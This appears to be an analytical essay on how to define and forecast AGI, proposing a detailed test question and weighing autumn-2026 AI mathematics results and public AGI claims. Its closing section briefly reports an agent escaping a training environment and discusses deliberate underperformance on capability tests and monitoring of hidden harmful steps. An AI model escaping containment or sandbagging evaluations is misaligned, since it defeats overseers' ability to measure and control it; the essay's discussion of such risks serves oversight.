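When results are years away, organisers can instead score forecasters by how close they are to the group's average. This works when the group is usually right, but for AGI dates it would penalise anyone who saw something the others had missed.

The AI Digest's survey shows what one-year questions can reveal. It had 421 participants, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030.

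| Result for 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
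| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The group predicted two of the five benchmarks almost exactly but missed revenue by nearly half. It also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of three other risks, giving probabilities of 60%, 30% and 65%, and all three ratings rose. The average Brier score of these three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge a forecaster's accuracy.

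Skill at such questions may not carry over to forecasting AGI. Sarma and colleagues warn that a forecaster can be well calibrated on short, precise questions and badly calibrated on long, vague ones. Short questions may also fail to separate opposing views, as with the early and late HLMI forecasters. Matthew Barnett predicted in 2025 that *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid AI progress, would look roughly correct "based on vibes" until around 2029, but that US economic growth wouldn't exceed 15% in any year up to then. Benchmark results in 2026 or 2027 can't distinguish his forecast from the scenario.

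Short-term questions are most useful when forecasters who disagree about AGI answer them differently. Each side could write down the result in the next year that would most surprise the other, and then both could assign a probability to every result.

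## A specimen question tested on the evidence of 2026

A single question can combine the rules for tasks, people, machines and scoring. The example below, which anyone may copy, uses the best-specialist reading of "smarter than any individual human" and covers only cognitive work at a computer.

### The specimen question

*On what date will one AI system first match proven top performers in at least 90% of the fields of work that a person can do entirely at a computer?*

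| Subject | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Forecasters state the probability that this will have happened by 31 December of each year from 2027 to 2035. | Scoring can start before the event happens, and forecasters can leave some probability for later dates or never. |
| Fields | Each September from 2027, the panel draws 40 occupations by lot from the 2018 edition of the US government's Standard Occupational Classification. Before the first draw, it publishes a list of the occupations that a person can do entirely at a computer, and it draws only from those. | Statisticians compiled the classification for other purposes, so neither side of a bet could have slanted it. |
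| Tasks | For each field, practitioners with no ties to an AI developer write two new tasks, one lasting a day and one lasting a working week. They keep both secret until the test. | New tasks can't be in the training data, and a week is long enough for early mistakes to matter. |
| Human standard | Three people do the tasks in each field. Each has finished in the top three of an open national or international contest in the past five years. If the field has no contest, its professional association chooses them on their record. They may use any software except generative AI. | A random sample would almost certainly miss people this good. |
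| System | One model does every task, in any number of copies but with the same surrounding software. Nobody may help it once a task has begun. | This rules out a collection of specialised programs and a hidden human expert. |
| Time and cost | People and AI have eight hours for the short task and five days for the long one. Each person works 40 hours in those five days. The organisers pay people $300 an hour, and the AI may spend no more on a task than one person earns from it. | Without a cap, the result could depend on who owns the most computers. |
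| Passing a field | Three judges mark each piece of work out of 100 without knowing who produced it. The AI passes if its average is no more than two marks below the best person's average. | Without a small margin, an AI exactly as good as the best person would often fail through bad luck. |
| Passing the test | The AI must pass at least 36 of the 40 fields and be no more than 20 marks behind in any other. It must do so again on a new draw within six months. | The 20-mark limit stops "90%" from hiding a few hopeless fields, and the second test guards against a lucky draw. |
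| Unreleased systems | An unreleased system counts if its developer enters it for the test. The date that counts is the day it finishes the first test, provided the panel publishes both results within a year. | AI can have an ability before customers can use it, but outsiders shouldn't have to trust a company's description. |
| Panel | The Royal Society in London appoints five people to run the test and settle disputes. If it withdraws, the US National Academy of Sciences appoints them. None may work for an AI developer or own shares in one. | The question survives if one institution drops out, and nobody judges a result that affects their own income. |
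| No test | If nobody runs the test in a given year, the panel states the probability that an AI existing on 31 December would have passed, and uses it to score the forecasts. If there is no panel, the question ends without a result. | A lack of money for testing shouldn't count as a failure by AI. |

Neither institution has agreed to this, and a real question would need their consent before it opened. Three people in each of 40 fields, each working 48 hours at $300 an hour, would cost about $1.7 million, and paying the judges would add to that. Two friends making a bet could draw ten fields instead and accept a less certain answer.

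Requiring 36 passes out of 40 separates strong systems from weaker ones fairly well. An AI that could pass 95% of eligible fields has about a 95% chance of reaching that mark, and one that could pass 80% has about an 8% chance. But if the panel runs the test every year, the weaker system has about a one-in-three chance of passing at least once in five years by luck. The second test cuts its chance to about 0.6% in any one year, while the stronger system still has a 91% chance of passing both.

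Every eligible occupation has the same chance of being drawn, however many people it employs. Weighting the draw by employment would fill the test with clerical and sales jobs, which would be reasonable for a forecast about the labour market but less so for one about intelligence.

The three people in a field may not include the best in the world. If an AI passes, the forecaster can say it matches proven top performers in most computer work, which is slightly weaker than saying it matches everyone alive.

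### Two sibling questions

The first sibling question uses the composite reading. *On what date will one AI system first have a higher total score across 40 fields of computer work than any person of exceptionally broad ability?* Each of thirty people with strong records in at least three unrelated fields does the day-long task in all 40 fields, which takes eight working weeks. The AI's total must be at least 10% higher than the best person's, and must stay ahead if the panel doubles the weight of any one of the 23 major groups in the classification.

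The same people have to do every task because the composite reading compares totals. The question omits the long tasks because 40 of them would take each person most of a year. The 10% lead allows for people more able than these thirty. Its size is a guess, since nobody has measured those people. The reweighting rule prevents one cluster of similar jobs, such as computing, from deciding the result.

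The second sibling question adds physical work. *On what date will one AI system, using one design of robot wherever it needs a body, first match proven top performers in at least 90% of all fields of work?* The panel draws from all 867 occupations in the classification. The robot has to work with real equipment, and the cost of hiring the robot counts towards the spending cap. The AI may not use a human assistant, who might quietly correct its mistakes. The other rules stay the same.

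### The proofs of autumn 2026

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence for the view that AI has overtaken the best humans. In October and November 2026, AI proved results that specialists had been trying to prove for decades, though people contributed much more to some of the proofs than to others.

Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture (2002) implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating a standard approximation method is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. OpenAI published a proof of it on 6 October, in a batch of results that OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes to an unreleased internal model. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so if this proof was typical, people did little more than pose the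 problem.

The proof also contains new ideas. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years towards proving the conjecture, wrote that it invents a "completely new bizarre code". Her husband quotes her in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). Human experts were also still making progress. *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish a milestone result when they heard rumours of an AI proof.

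On 18 October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room it takes to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. A Lean version of the proof was ready the next day. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

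The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, involved much more human work. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. According to his account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began in an easier setting and then steered the work towards one in which he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made an important suggestion near the end. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", but Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed its human guide's expertise. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, also notes that Alpöge worked with Claude for months, whereas OpenAI used single prompts.

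Under the specimen question's rules, the Riemann proof would not count for either side. Alpöge used generative AI and steered it, so neither he nor the AI worked unaided. The proof is excellent evidence of what a specialist and an AI can do together, which is a different question from whether AI is smarter than any individual human.

The checking was better than in almost any benchmark. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the statement experts had vetted, and several proof checkers accepted it.

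On the same day, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a rival 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that about eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. This is only one unfinished draft, but it suggests that AI can already help find errors in a long argument that specialists had been reading for months.

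In the following days, OpenAI and Anthropic both proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the famous P versus NP problem. OpenAI also proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how quickly the number of arithmetic operations grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4. According to *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026), many experts had been extremely confident that it was 2, so on that problem AI did more than fill in the details of an expected answer.

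### How far the proofs count

AI beat every human who had tried to prove the Unique Games Conjecture. But mathematics is a small part of the specimen question. "Mathematicians" and "computer and information research scientists" are two entries in the occupational list. If the panel finds 400 occupations eligible, a draw of 40 has a 19% chance of including at least one of them. Even if it includes both, the AI still has to pass at least 34 of the other 38 occupations.

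The proofs also don't give a success rate, because OpenAI chose which results to publish and a list of successes leaves out the failed attempts. Even the number of successes depends on how people count them. Aaronson counted 372 in the October release, Quanta Magazine counted 377, and Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, counted 706. A forecast about the number of "major results" would need to define a result.

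The October release also shows why the rule on unreleased systems matters. OpenAI began training the model on 28 August, and by 21 September the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The Unique Games paper is dated 23 September, but OpenAI didn't publish it until 6 October. A bet with a deadline of 30 September would have closed after the model had the ability but before this proof was public. Neither date would count under the specimen question because OpenAI hadn't entered the model for a test.

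Forecasters underestimated AI here. Williams reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize Problem in 2026. Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. The 10% forecast has a Brier score of 0.81. A miss this large is a reason to put more probability on early dates in fields where AI is already strong, although one miss doesn't make the superforecasters bad at forecasting.

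It is much less clear whether the same surprise is coming in other fields. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. In mathematics, a computer can check the answer and a model can use those checks to correct itself, but a wedding planner doesn't find out whether the plan was good until the day of the wedding.

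### Evidence from other work

The mathematics papers provide some evidence of how well AI systems write. Moshkovitz complained that the Unique Games paper was so badly written that it was "impossible to read it without AI help". The paper cited earlier work without explaining why that work could be used despite known impossibility results. Written versions of Alpöge's proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, so he published only the code. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, expects that understanding the proof will take some time. The AI systems of autumn 2026 were worse at explaining proofs than the best human mathematicians, who can usually explain a proof to their colleagues.

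However, OpenAI's systems may have had no incentive to write well, and the company has promised better exposition in future releases. When Moshkovitz couldn't follow one part of the paper, she asked GPT-6 Astra, which gathered the claims she needed from different places in it. Tao also lists a human-readable proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow that three mathematicians wrote with heavy AI assistance. A test of mathematical writing should therefore require an explanation and have readers judge it, instead of relying on whatever write-up accompanied a discovery.

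The question should also specify which document the judges mark. As Torres describes, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written proof. The Lean check can therefore be entirely correct without giving a judge any evidence about the written argument.

The record on long projects is mixed. AI agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem without steering, but they worked from a list of intermediate statements. The job also had an unusually clear goal, and each step could be checked immediately. The first run would have cost an estimated $300,000, which is 25 times the specimen's limit for a week-long task. On Epoch AI's own office work, where the goals are less clear, no model met the standard for an employee. Even the best-scoring model on FrontierCode produced a lot of software work that a maintainer would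 reject.

GPT-6 Astra can learn an unfamiliar game faster than a typical person. But learning a job requires remembering instructions and not repeating mistakes over months, which a game that lasts an hour or two doesn't test. A fair test would give the AI and a talented new employee the same job for three months and compare their work in the last week.

There is even less evidence about working with people. Customer-support benchmarks use short conversations, but the hardest parts of working with people often depend on whether colleagues trust someone after a disagreement. The specimen question covers this only partly. A computer-based manager could take part through video calls, but five days is too short to tell whether her team will stay.

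*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) measured physical work directly by giving general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid robot on ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, which is impressive for a model built mainly to process language. A simulation leaves out worn parts, slippery floors and other things that make real robots fail. The 61% also can't be compared with human performance without results from people controlling the same robot.

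### A verdict for each reading

| Reading | Record to early December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Best-specialist, every task at a computer | fails | four of ten professional forecasters on Metaculus finished above every bot in summer 2026, and mathematicians still explain proofs better |
| Best-specialist, 90% of computer fields (the specimen question) | untested, probably fails | AI didn't meet an ordinary employee's standard on Epoch's tasks, and top performers are better than that |
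| Composite, at a computer | untested, may already be true | nobody has compared AI's total with the totals of broadly able people |
| Head-to-head, at a computer | untested, may already be true | the same measurements are missing |
| Best-specialist, every task including physical ones | fails | the failures at a computer are enough |
| Best-specialist, 90% of all fields | untested, almost certainly fails | AI still often fails at tasks with a simulated body |

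The result is closest under the composite reading. Suppose the AI averages 60 marks across the 40 fields, for a total of 2,400. A remarkable person gets 90 marks in each of five fields and averages 40 in the other 35, for a total of 1,850. The AI wins easily, although she beats it by 30 marks in every field she knows well. To deny the AI the required 10% lead, she would need to average about 50 in the other 35 fields.

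It is uncertain whether anyone could do that. On the GPQA science questions, skilled people from other fields scored only nine points above guessing. This suggests that even very able people do badly outside their own subjects, which favours the AI. But much office work requires less specialised knowledge than doctoral chemistry, and an intelligent outsider with a day to prepare might do a decent job of scheduling or customer research. Running the thirty-person test would resolve this and would cost around $3 million.

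If a panel had to apply the specimen's fallback rule at the end of 2026, it should put the probability that an existing AI would pass well below 10%. OpenAI and Anthropic have unreleased systems that may be much better than the ones outsiders have tested, so zero would be too confident. For the composite question, a reasonable panel could give a probability above 50%.

### Claims that AGI has arrived

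Public claims about AGI in 2026 mostly compare AI with a weaker opponent than the best specialist, or measure something other than performance. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that OpenAI claimed AGI had arrived or was close when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At the launch, Greg Brockman spoke of an "AGI era". The phrase sets no threshold that could be tested, so it doesn't fit any of the three readings. If Brockman was using the definition in OpenAI's charter, the nearest is the head-to-head reading weighted by economic value, which is untested.

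Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told TIME in August about an internal system that the company would have by the end of the year. On any reading, his statement concerns what OpenAI will have, not what it will release or let others test, so the specimen question would count the system only if OpenAI entered it. Proofs published from an internal model are evidence of its mathematical ability, but they can't establish a composite claim, let alone a best-specialist one.

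A comment article in *Nature* in 2026 argued that human-level AI already exists. If "human-level" means the level of a typical person, it is a lower standard than any of the three readings of Musk's 2024 forecast. The article's conclusion could therefore be correct even if the forecast was false on all three.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google made a different argument to Musser: "We got AGI when we started to have language." In his view, as in the Levels of AGI scale, generality is separate from level of ability, so the first large language models were general although they could barely write. This claim is about breadth, so whether a model outperforms people has no bearing on it.

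Two pioneers of AGI research disagree with him. Joscha Bach argues that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet and should learn better than people do from much less. This is close to Chollet's definition, which a system could fail to meet even if it won in every field in the specimen question. Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, says it does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and lacks a creative spark. That is a head-to-head comparison with one person, and the result depends heavily on the time limit, since speed can be decisive when both sides have eight hours. The October proofs came from OpenAI's internal model, not the version of Astra that customers can use, so they don't refute Goertzel.

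Gary Marcus's objections mostly rely on the best-specialist reading. Almost no one can write a prize-winning book or make a major scientific discovery, so an AI's failure to do either doesn't settle the composite claim. His complaint that Jensen Huang gave no definition applies to every reading, and Huang could have answered it with a one-sentence definition.

Others treat the Riemann proof as a sign of danger. Williams quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky calling the hypothesis the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". This reasoning uses one very hard task as evidence of general ability. The evidence would be stronger if Claude had solved the problem alone, but a specialist guided it for months, which makes it harder to tell how much of the ability was Claude's. Two days after the proof came out, Musk announced the arrival of "Unequivocal super intelligence", which is the strongest of these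 claims and the least supported by the evidence.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes two principles: the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a developer would have to show that it has enough safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind. In September, after an agent had escaped from a training environment, the company suspended both training and testing of its strongest models, which it says came "at a real competitive cost".

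Such a rule needs a measure of AI ability relative to people. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". But language models overtook people at predicting text years ago, so perplexity can't show how far ahead they are at anything else. It could still be used to limit models relative to one another, though not relative to people, for example by forbidding any developer to go below a stated loss on a shared text.

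The specimen question comes closer to what OpenAI's proposal needs, but it would have to change in three ways. First, entry would have to be compulsory, and the testers would need enough access to the model to detect deliberate underperformance. A company that wants to claim a record will try to pass, but one that faces a legal limit has a reason to make its system fail.

The test would also have to measure ability beyond that of the best human. Once an AI wins all 40 fields, the result can't show whether it is slightly ahead or far ahead. One solution is to handicap the AI until it only ties. If it matches top performers on a week-long task with $1,200 of computing instead of the full $12,000, it has a tenfold advantage in cost. This would give regulators a number that compares the AI with people. It would miss abilities that no person has, such as proving the Unique Games Conjecture, so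 the panel would need to record those separately.

The third problem is timing. The specimen question tests a finished system once a year, but OpenAI's internal model resolved more than 100 open problems within 24 days of the start of its training. A limit that applies only after an annual test could take effect long after a system has exceeded it. Regulators would need cheaper tests during training, using perplexity or a capability index to trigger the full comparison with people.

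Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI does say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That condition may be easier to define than a general lead over humans. A regulator could give trained reviewers a fixed time to explain how a system reached a result, or to find a harmful step that testers had hidden in its work. On 21 November, mathematicians could confirm that all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof were valid but could not yet explain how it worked. Whether that counts as successful monitoring depends on what the rule requires people to understand.
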